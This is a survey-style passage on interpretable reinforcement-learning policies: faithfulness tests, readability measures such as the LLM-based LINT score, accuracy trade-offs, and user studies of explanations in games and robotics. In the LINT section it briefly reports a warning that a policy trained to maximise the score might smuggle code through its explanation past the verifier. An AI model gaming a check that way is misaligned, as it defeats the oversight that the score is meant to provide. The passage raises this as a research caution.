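| Tree, program or rules over measured quantities | The steps a person reads produce the action | Whether the measurements are right |
| Concept bottleneck without a side channel | Inputs with the same concept scores get the same output | Whether the scores carry extra information |
| Concept model with a side channel | The concepts are available to the final step | How many outputs change without the side channel |
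| Rules over concepts learned without labels | The output follows from the reported concepts | Whether the concepts match their names |
| Select-then-predict model | The classifier receives only the selected words | Whether the selection gives away the answer |
| Prototype model | The output comes from the similarity scores | What the network treats as similar |
| Reward decomposition | The parts add up to the value the agent compares | Whether the agent later receives those rewards |
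| Language model with additive concepts | The contributions add up to the word's score | Whether the names fit, and how much is unnamed |

Many of these tests involve changing something and running the model again. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate this for explanations that a language model writes about agents in the survival game Crafter. Their system splits a draft explanation into claims. If one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the system can remove the iron from the game state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

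Across 41 scenarios, explanations correctly predicted the agent's action in edited states 17% of the time without this check and 46% with it. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without testing it gave 18%. A language model rated the checked and unchecked explanations as equally informative, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

Engineers could test the driving model the same way, by adding a pedestrian to an image of an empty road and checking which concept changes. The car would correctly stop, but the concept that changed would be "red light."

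## How is readability measured, and what does it cost in performance?

Many papers call a policy interpretable because it is a tree or a program. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, observe that researchers usually print a few programs and call them interpretable. The form alone does little to guarantee readability, because a neural network can also be written as a program. Researchers need a way to measure readability before they can test whether more readable policies perform worse.

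### Reading one decision or the whole policy

Working out one action from a decision tree takes less effort than reading the whole policy, and the gap widens as the tree gets deeper. In a balanced tree with ten levels of questions, at five seconds per question, a person could work out one action in 50 seconds but would need about 85 minutes to read every question.

A neural network uses nearly all of its weights in every decision, so it doesn't have this gap. The table compares some possible cart-pole policies, including a network with two layers of 16 units.

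| Policy | Work for one action | Size of the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 3 levels | 3 comparisons | 7 questions |
| Tree with 10 levels | 10 comparisons | 1,023 questions |
| Tree with 20 levels | 20 comparisons | 1,048,575 questions |
| One weighted sum per action | 8 multiplications | 10 numbers |
| Small neural network | 352 multiplications | 386 numbers |

A single action is much easier to follow in the ten-level tree than in the network, but the full tree takes longer to read. This supports Lipton's remark that a compact network may be more transparent than an unwieldy tree. Still, someone who reads all 386 numbers in the network probably understands less than someone who reads 386 of the tree's questions, because each weight's effect depends on so many others.

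### Timing 40,000 policies

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) estimated both kinds of effort without human readers, because user studies are expensive and researchers don't agree on a definition of interpretability. They used imitation learning to distil expert networks into about 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games represented as lists of objects. The policies came from four families: linear policies (weighted sums of the inputs), ordinary decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks.

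The time a program takes to choose an action is a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Engineers normally run networks with libraries that multiply whole tables of weights in one call, which makes a network look easier to follow than a person would find it. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as plain sequential Python code, a step they call unfolding. A weighted sum of four inputs becomes four multiplications and the additions between them, and a decision tree becomes nested if-else statements.

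Run times are hard to interpret as a measure of readability. Ahmed and colleagues found that their Atari-playing code, written by a language model, chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, while a PPO network took 76.5. Some of that difference may come from the software that runs the network, so it doesn't show that the code is seven times easier to read.

From their measurements, Kohler and colleagues drew conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which had found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. But no type of model offered the best balance between simplicity and performance on every task. In lunar landing, policies could be simplified up to a point without performing worse. In Pendulum, a policy had to be fairly simple to do well.

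Some fairly simple policies could also control the half-cheetah robot and play Pong. None matched the expert on Seaquest, where the list of objects is much longer. The evidence on Atari is limited, since Atari games account for only about 1% of the policies.

Results also vary from robot to robot. Ringer and Tokic, who built on this work, distilled a tree that matched its expert's return of 355 on Swimmer, a snake-like robot, but their trees for the half-cheetah and the two-legged walker fell far short of the experts.

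Kohler and colleagues also tested whether simpler policies are easier to verify. They generated random queries about whether a policy could ever choose a certain action in a certain region of states, and timed a solver on the queries where the answer was no. Verification took much less time for smaller and faster networks. They tested only neural networks because trees need different software, so the times would not be comparable. The result therefore supports using run time and size to compare networks with each other, but not with trees.

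### What run time and size leave out

Neither stand-in measures whether the inputs mean anything to a reader. Take two versions of a Pong rule:

- if ball_height < paddle_height, move up
- if x17 < x4, move up

The two versions take the same time to run, but a reader can see what the agent is doing only in the first. If size is measured in bytes, the first version looks worse because its names are longer. Measuring run time and size also can't reveal a fault like the Pong agent's reliance on its opponent, because comparing the wrong paddle takes no longer than comparing the right one.

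A policy's size also depends on how carefully someone has simplified it. Ringer and Tokic found that their cart-pole tree grew far larger than necessary when they allowed it up to 1,024 leaves. The tree-building algorithm doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, so it can produce two neighbouring leaves with the same action. Merging them removes a question without changing any decision. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but they acknowledge that a larger tree may be easier to read if its quantities are clearer.

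Researchers can also time people instead of programs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a test in which 30 people trained in reinforcement learning had to infer which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. A test like this includes the effort of understanding the inputs, but it still covers only single decisions.

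### Having one language model explain and another rebuild

Bashir and colleagues propose a score called LINT that depends on meaning as well as length. The idea is that if someone can explain a program in ordinary language well enough for another person to rebuild it, the program is probably readable. Language models take the place of both people:

1. An explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language. It writes a high-level explanation without going line by line or using programming jargon.
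2. A verifier checks the explanation for jargon and for commands copied from the programming language. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. A reconstructor receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program. It writes five programs from them.
4. The researchers compare how each rebuilt program behaves with how the original behaves, and keep the best result. The LINT score is the average of these results over all the programs tested.

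The explanation must be restricted, because otherwise the explainer could list every weight in a neural network, and the reconstructor could copy an unreadable model perfectly.

Bashir and colleagues validated the score by deliberately making programs harder to read. They began with ten standard C programming problems, such as sorting a list. GPT-4 correctly rebuilt all ten ordinary solutions but none of the obscure ones, which had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code.

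They then used 20 policies that a search algorithm had written for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. They added 10 or 23 lines of code to each policy without changing what it did. The last column compares each original with another policy chosen at random from the 20.

| Comparison with the original policy | No added lines | 10 added lines | 23 added lines | Random other policy |
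|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action (higher is better) | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Same match result (higher is better) | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| Difference in units and resources (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 | 0.418 |

The score fell as the amount of useless code grew. With 23 added lines, the rebuilt policies were no closer to the originals than a random policy from the same set. The explanations of the unaltered policies were clearly informative, because GPT-4 reproduced only 42% of match results when it had to write a good policy for the same map without an explanation.

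This validation is weaker than it may seem, because counting lines would also have ranked the three versions of each MicroRTS policy correctly. The C programs test meaning better, but they solve familiar problems. An explainer that recognises a sorting program can output that it sorts a list, and the reconstructor can then generate a standard sorting program without any information about how the original worked.

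The score measures whether the explanation conveys the program's behaviour, but the explanation itself may be inaccurate. In one example, the original policy makes units attack any enemy in range, while the explanation describes them as staying idle and guarding the base. The reconstructor still restored the attack command, perhaps because it also had the description of the language.

### What would a stronger model do to the score?

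All of these results come from GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A stronger model might correctly explain the programs with useless lines and the prize-winning C code, which would raise the scores without making the programs any easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the beginners who are supposed to learn from a policy. It can also have less knowledge than the intended readers, for example if they work with a specialised programming language.

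A stronger reconstructor might also guess the program from general knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tests where a language model uses explanations to predict a text classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. Without any explanations or examples, the language model scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations usually raised its scores only slightly.

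Hiding the class names created another shortcut. The best "explanation" then revealed which class each anonymous label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

LINT scores are therefore comparable only when the same model produced them, and each new model needs its own test without explanations. Bashir and colleagues also advise against training policies to maximise the score, because a system trained that way might learn to pass code through the explanation in a form the verifier doesn't recognise.

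### Why a simple model might be just as good

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that for many problems a small tree or program could perform as well as a network. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. In the same paper, he described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin argues that this effect undermines Breiman's claim about complexity.

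In her explanation, noise in the outcomes makes a complicated model tend to fit accidents in its training data and do worse on new data, so analysts have to choose from a simpler class of models. Noise also increases the share of models in that class that perform about equally well. If the good models fill a large enough region of the space of possible models, that region probably includes some simple ones, because simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones.

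When Rudin was predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model. Engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped her team correct the data.

The argument depends on noise in the data. Rudin makes an exception for vision and language, where there is little noise (an image of a chair always contains a chair) and complex networks perform best. The performance losses reported for sequence models roughly fit this pattern. IB-Forecast was about as accurate as the best opaque forecasters on most of the noisy measurements. Steerling-8B scored below other language models, though it also used less computing power.

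Rudin's argument doesn't transfer directly to agents, because many control tasks and games contain little noise. But a simple policy can still differ from the expert with almost no loss in performance wherever the choice of action hardly matters.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that the Rashomon effect also occurs in policies. They trained several networks on the same expert's actions and used formal verification to find those that behaved identically in every state they could reach. Some of these networks still relied on different inputs. But every policy in the experiment was a neural network, so the result doesn't show that any of them is simple.

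### A proof for mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that an optimal shallow tree exists for one kind of task, in which an agent must reach a goal by the shortest route around rectangular obstacles. They extend the sides of every obstacle across the maze and add lines through the goal, which divides the maze into cells. Some shortest route always goes from the start to a corner of the starting cell, then from corner to corner to the goal. The tree therefore only has to find the agent's cell and choose the best corner.

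With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 vertical and 201 horizontal lines. The tree can find the right column in eight questions by repeatedly halving the candidates, and the right row in another eight. It then compares the routes through the corners with a few more questions. For k obstacles in d dimensions, the depth grows at most in proportion to log k + 2^d.

This is a strong result about the effort of working out one action, but it is much weaker for someone who wants to read the whole policy, because 201 lines in each direction can create about 40,000 cells, and the tree needs a path for each. The 2^d term also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 in ten dimensions.

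### When no small tree is enough

Other tasks have no shallow tree that works well. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how well trees built from simple questions can copy a yes-or-no rule. Suppose an agent should brake inside a circle and accelerate outside it. What a tree can do depends on the questions and on where the states lie:

- If the questions concern only vertical position, no tree can copy the rule accurately, because points inside and outside the circle can have the same height.
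- If a question can draw any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle with a polygon. But when the states cluster ever more closely around the edge, the tree needs more and more questions, and no fixed depth is enough for every set of states.
- If no states lie in a narrow band around the edge, one polygon fits inside that band, and a tree of fixed depth copies the rule perfectly.

Bressan and colleagues prove that, for any suitably simple kind of question, every rule falls into one of these three cases. However, their theory measures error by the number of wrong answers, whereas an agent's performance is measured by reward. Near the boundary between two actions, the expected returns are often almost equal, so a tree that puts the boundary slightly in the wrong place may lose very little reward. The loss can be large when a small difference in position determines whether the agent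 falls off a cliff.

For the hardest tasks, the only evidence that readable policies perform worse is that nobody has found one that matches the best opaque policy. In 2022, Mansour and colleagues listed protein folding, Go, chess and Atari as examples, and noted that good readable policies might still exist. Atari is no longer a clear case, because programs written by a language model have since beaten a long-trained network on three of six games. For agents trained on stored experience, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* reports that compact trees lose a lot of performance and that trees large enough to compete are too large for people to check.

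### What a tree can represent and what training finds

A readable policy may perform poorly because no good policy of that form exists, or because training failed to find one. Rudin argues that Breiman confused the two. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, based on trees from CART, which chooses one question at a time. Newer algorithms optimise the whole tree and can often find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

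Training may rarely find a simple optimal policy for an agent, even when one exists. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) show this in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, using a grid of four cells with a goal at the bottom right. A tree with one question is optimal. It moves the agent right if it is in the left column and down otherwise. Q-learning, a standard method, found this tree in only 3% of training runs, but found an optimal policy in 50% of runs when it was not restricted to trees.

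The method Kohler and colleagues tested treats each question in the tree as an extra action that the agent can take before it moves. The agent can base its choice only on the answers it has received since its last move. Before it asks anything, all four cells look the same, although the best move differs between them. Its estimate for "position unknown" therefore mixes several situations, and changing what it does in one can alter the estimates for the others. Training most often produced a tree with no questions that always moved the agent in the same direction. When they gave the same kind of learner a task without this hidden information, it consistently found the best tree.

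Imitation can also miss the one-question tree, even with a perfect expert. All actions are equally good once the agent has reached the goal, so an expert might go left there. Its policy then uses three different actions across the grid, which a one-question tree cannot copy because it has only two leaves. This often happened when the expert broke ties by always taking the first action on its list, and imitation found fewer optimal trees. When the expert broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the optimal tree.

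Not every way of training a tree fails like this. Kohler and colleagues recommend imitation or methods that fix the tree's structure in advance, and DTPO and SYMPOL have trained good small trees directly from rewards. But the experiment shows why a readable policy's lower return is only an upper limit on the loss due to readability, since poor training may explain part of it. Researchers can measure that loss directly in small tasks with known rules by searching for the best tree of a given size, but nobody knows how much of the gap in a game like Seaquest would remain with better training.

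## Do the explanations help people?

Run time, program size and language models can serve as proxies for human readers, but only an experiment with people can show that an explanation helps anyone. Only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) that Milani and colleagues surveyed included such an experiment, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

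Many experiments only ask participants for their opinion of the explanations. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should also measure what people can do with them. They list several ways to do this:

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether a person can predict the agent's next move | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long plans |
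| Goal | Whether a person can pick the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Whether a person can predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Whether a person knows what would change the agent's action | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
| Team score | How well a person and an agent do a task together | A team may do well without any explanation |
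| Conflicts | How often teammates get in each other's way | Hard to count |
| Time | How long a person takes | Very noisy |

They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation. If people with an explanation predict 75% of an agent's moves, researchers can't tell whether the explanation helped unless they know how many moves people predict without one.

### Describing an agent and predicting its next move

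Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, each about which quarter of the map to attack. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. Reward bars chart the return the agent expects from each kind of reward.

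For each decision, participants first predicted the agent's attack and then saw its choice, with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, for example that the agent tries to maximise its score.

People who saw both the saliency maps and the reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw only the game (p = 0.005, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Seeing just one of the two explanations did not significantly improve descriptions over seeing only the game. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and found a clear benefit (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

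The reward bars probably also helped some participants notice the flaw in the agent's values, which still included penalties for random attacks on friendly units that the agent no longer made. Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen reward bars, though most people who saw the bars missed it. About half the participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would have seen them is about 0.4%.

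The evidence is weaker that saliency maps especially helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps. If the maps made no difference, a split at least that favourable to them would occur about 15% of the time.

Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation and didn't improve during the session. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than guessing. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw only the game predicted correctly, so explanations could add little.

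At three decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant who saw only the game correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and one complained that the maps and bars were confusing. This group ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

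Anderson and colleagues' participants had to predict each move before they saw its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier moves. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, gave the explanation first. Their 29 participants watched an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue task and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

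- The researchers distilled the agent into a decision tree, and a language model turned the tree's path for the current state into prose.
- A language model wrote the explanation from examples of the agent's behaviour, without the tree.
- A template turned the tree's path into text, without a language model.
- A human expert wrote the explanation.

People's odds of making a correct prediction were about four times as high with prose based on the tree as with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80% of the time. The odds were also about 14 times as high as with prose based on examples and 18 times as high as with the template. Results with the tree-based prose and the expert's explanations did not differ significantly.

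The template did poorly even though it presented the same rules as the prose, which is awkward for designers of readable policies. Judging by the odds, people may have predicted worse with it than with no explanation. A list of correct rules may be of little use until someone works out what they imply about the agent's intentions.

A language model that describes the tree's path in words can add false statements. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark anything false or illogical, and found no significant relation between the statements they marked and the real errors. Even an accurate description of the path could misdescribe the agent, since the tree only imitated the agent.

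### Judging priorities and foreseeing failures

Septon and colleagues tested whether reward bars help people work out which rewards an agent prioritises. They analysed answers from 127 online participants for a motorway driving task and 159 for Pacman. The agents in each task had different priorities. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

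Half the groups saw still images with reward bars, and the others saw short videos without them. The researchers also varied whether they showed randomly sampled moments or those where the agent's choice of action mattered most.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both tasks. Choosing important moments helped in the Pacman videos but not in the driving videos. It may also have helped when an agent's priorities were nearly equal, as with the driving agent that valued speed slightly more than lane changes. For that agent, people were right 55% of the time with reward bars and important moments, and 44% with reward bars and random moments. With videos alone, they were right 26% of the time with important moments and 18% with random ones. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so the videos alone may have misled people about this agent.

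The task suited reward bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because the bars display almost exactly what participants were asked about. In Pacman, the researchers had also decided which priorities were correct partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers shown in the bars. That part of the experiment may therefore show little more than participants' ability to read the bars.

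Vamshi and Yang tested whether prototypes help people foresee failures. They showed 20 driving scenes to two groups of 25 people, who rated how likely the car was to drive safely. One group saw the prototypes, which are example states that the car's policy compares with its current state. The other group read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to complete the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available.

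In ten scenes from the ordinary track, the car drove safely, and the two groups gave similar ratings. The other ten scenes contained new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. The group without examples tended to overestimate its safety there, while the group with examples gave more accurate ratings.

This is a useful result, because an explanation is most valuable when it helps people anticipate a failure. But the examples might have helped just by showing what an ordinary track looks like, which made the obstacles stand out. A few photographs from training could have the same effect without a prototype policy. The mention of millions of simulations may also have made the other group more confident in the car.

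### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding each for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. The last two columns of the table give average ratings from 1 to 5.

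| What the explanation showed | Correct goal | Confidence | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Only the video gave accuracies clearly above that for every goal, from 40.5% to 69.3%. Even with the video, fewer than half of the participants identified at least three of the four goals.

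With the forecast of rewards, people did well only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, where they were right 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the minus sign. With the description of the next action, they were right 46.5% of the time for the agent whose goal was to survive, but this may partly reflect that participants chose "survive" more often than any other answer, whatever the agent was doing. Saliency maps consistently misled people; the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

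Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With the video, people who felt very confident were right 60.3% of the time, compared with 31.2% for those who felt unconfident. With the description of the next action, people who felt very confident were right only 20.8% of the time. People were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and 24% of those answers were right.

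Towers and colleagues added these explanations to opaque neural agents, so their experiment compares kinds of explanation and doesn't test whether agents with readable architectures are easier to understand. The most successful explanation was a video of the agent's behavior, which doesn't show how the agent computes its actions. People learned more about the agent's goal from the video than from seeing which pixels influenced the agent. A readable tree might not have revealed the goal either, since agents with different goals can have identical trees.

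The experiment had no group without explanations, although Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as a baseline. Some participants found the survey confusing. Participants had to learn four kinds of explanation and answer 16 questions about goals, and half finished within about 14 minutes. With more training, they might have made better use of the reward forecasts, the most technical explanation.

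### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh and colleagues gave people the more practical task of finding out why an agent had failed. Their 70 online participants watched an agent try to make coffee in a simulated world after someone had tampered with the scene. To explain each failure, participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases for what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

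All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture, generated by the reverse world model, of the scene in which the agent would have been expected to act correctly. The other 33 did not see these pictures.

| What had happened | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
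| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four cases | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The generated pictures helped in all four cases, and people took about three and a half minutes per case with or without them. The last case was difficult even with the pictures, perhaps because people don't expect the agent to be affected by an object that the recipe doesn't need.

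This is the largest benefit in any of these experiments, but the set-up was favourable to the explanations. Each agent had trained in only one kitchen, so an ordinary photograph of that kitchen might have helped just as much, and the researchers did not test this. Participants also only had to identify what had changed, not rearrange the scene so that the agent succeeded.

### Playing alongside a readable teammate

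A person who works with an agent has less time to study it than a person who watches it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in the building game Minecraft. A robot teammate collected materials and crafted parts while a person built a house from 89 pieces. The robot used two small decision trees the researchers had written by hand. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used the result to choose the robot's action.

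In the first experiment, 48 people watched recordings of the game that paused every two minutes for questions. Each person saw one recording with no explanation, one with a short phrase about the robot's current decision, and one with the full trees with the active branches highlighted. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

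In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house with the robot. Paleja and colleagues classed 13 of them as novices and 17 as experts by how fast they had built the same house alone.

Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not significantly faster with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and even slower when they saw both trees instead of only the one that chose the robot's actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already knew roughly what a helpful teammate would do, so the explanations only distracted them.

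The groups were small, and the researchers formed them only after noticing two clusters in the building times, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, the trees that helped spectators predict the robot did not make any group of players faster.

### Reading a teammate's policy or editing it

People may get more out of a readable policy if they can change it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In one kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass things to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but cooperation helped them make soups with mixed ingredients, which earned 50 points, while soups with one ingredient earned 30.

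The researchers trained tree policies with 256 leaves and then removed the branches that no state could reach. This left two leaves for the first kitchen and three for the second. Each leaf gave probabilities for actions such as "get an onion".

Fifty people took part, ten for each kind of teammate. They played four rounds in each kitchen and tried to get the best score in the last round.

| Teammate | Could the person see the policy? | What happened between rounds |
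|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Yes | The person could change its questions, actions and probabilities |
| Self-adjusting tree | Yes | The agent trained for five minutes on the person's recent play |
| Fixed tree | Yes | The person looked at the tree |
| Hidden tree | No | Nothing |
| Neural network | No | Nothing |

In the second kitchen, but not the first, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people who could only read it. People who saw the fixed tree did not score significantly higher in either kitchen than people who had the same teammate but could not see the tree.

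This last comparison is the experiment's most direct test of readability, because only the display differed. With ten people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trees were also so small that people may have worked out the rules just by playing, leaving little for the display to add.

The neural network produced the best results overall, beating all four kinds of tree teammate in the first kitchen and all but the editable tree in the second. But the network was already stronger before anyone played with it, so these differences don't show that opacity makes an agent a better teammate. With its simulated training partner, it had scored 403 in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the trees had scored 315 and 171. Paleja and colleagues had trouble training trees that cooperate well, which is a drawback of this kind of readable policy but not of showing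 it to people.

Neither approach did as well as a simple strategy the researchers wrote by hand. In the second kitchen, two scripted agents that shared ingredients scored 408, compared with 306 for two scripted agents that worked separately. No group of human players averaged close to 408. The comparison is not quite fair to them, because the scripted agents didn't have to coordinate with a human. But it does show that much better teamwork was possible than any trained agent achieved with people.

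Paleja and colleagues argue that common training methods produce agents that tend to work alone. The neural teammate had trained with varied partners, about a third of which acted at random, so it could not depend on its partners. In a separate trial with another published agent, a person tried to pass ingredients across a counter. The agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person gave up on sharing and worked the way the agent did, the team scored 40.

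Editing is one way to correct such habits, but not everyone could use it. In the second kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds. Usability ratings for the interface averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28, so some people found it easy and others very difficult. In the first kitchen, the editing group did worse overall than the neural network group, but in the later rounds a few people who edited their trees beat that group's best score. The benefit of an editable policy may therefore depend a great deal on who edits it.

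### Why satisfaction ratings are poor evidence

Researchers often ask participants whether an explanation was clear, satisfying or trustworthy. For example, in a study in *CausalXRL* (2026), people rated diagrams of what caused agents' actions. Average scores for understanding, satisfaction and sufficient information were between 4.38 and 4.63, so the paper concludes that people found the explanations highly effective. But people can give high ratings to explanations that don't help them, or that make them worse at a task.

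In the Minecraft experiment, novices and experts gave similar ratings, so Paleja and colleagues pooled them. People rated the robot with visible trees as more intelligent, and felt closer to it, compared with the robot that gave no explanation. But the trees did not speed up the novices, and explanations slowed the experts down, so the ratings alone would have been a poor guide to whether to show people the trees.

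Ratings can also fail to reflect a benefit. Septon and colleagues' participants judged the driving agents' priorities better with reward bars, but were no more confident or satisfied than people without them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the reward forecasts had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest average ratings. People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified the goal about half as often with the description.

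These mismatches arise partly because participants usually don't learn whether they have understood the agent correctly. In interviews with Zhang and colleagues, some participants recognised that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the alternative. They rated it for plausibility rather than faithfulness, reasoning that it could have been true of some other agent.

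Ratings may also reflect how well the agent performs. In Overcooked, people generally gave better ratings to teammates that helped them score more. If a readable agent gets better ratings than an opaque one, the reason may be its performance rather than its readability.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In Singh and colleagues' study, participants found more causes of failure with the generated pictures, and also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. But only the performance test shows that their satisfaction was justified.

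Gyevnar and Towers still see a use for ratings, because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike. They recommend collecting both ratings and objective measures and checking whether the two agree. A person who is confident in a false idea of the agent may be worse off than someone who received no explanation. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study that uses both kinds of measure. Participants work out an Atari agent's action from its readable policy, and they rate how much they trust agents in video clips. The first task has a right answer, but the trust ratings don't measure whether the trust is justified.

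Objective measures are also limited, because they show that an explanation is useful but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose meaningless highlights help users. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit for their own method and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose. That may be true for predicting a robot's next move, but an investigator who wants to know why the robot hit someone needs the actual cause.

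### Who took part?

None of these experiments tested clinicians, pilots or engineers using explanations in their own work. Most participants were students or paid online survey respondents. Participants were aged 18 to 23 in the Minecraft building experiment and 18 to 32 in the Overcooked experiment. Nearly all the tasks were games or simulations that lasted minutes or a few hours, so the experiments can't show how people would use an explanation after months with the same system.

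Results from these groups may not carry over to professionals. Minecraft experts reacted to explanations differently from novices, and familiarity with decision trees mattered in Overcooked. A doctor who questions an insulin dose knows far more about the task than someone who has just learned the rules of a game. That knowledge could make a readable policy more useful, because the doctor can recognise a bad rule, or less useful, because the doctor already knows most of what it contains.

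The 12 participants in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) were somewhat closer to practitioners, with moderate experience of operating robots. They corrected a real robot arm as it moved a mug. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people, but it had not properly learned one of these aims. The study compared explaining which aim was the problem with other ways of asking for help, such as letting people watch the robot's mistakes. Participants then demonstrated the correct movement three times for each task. This tests whether an explanation leads people to teach the robot better, which is closer to a robot operator's work than guessing the next move in a game.
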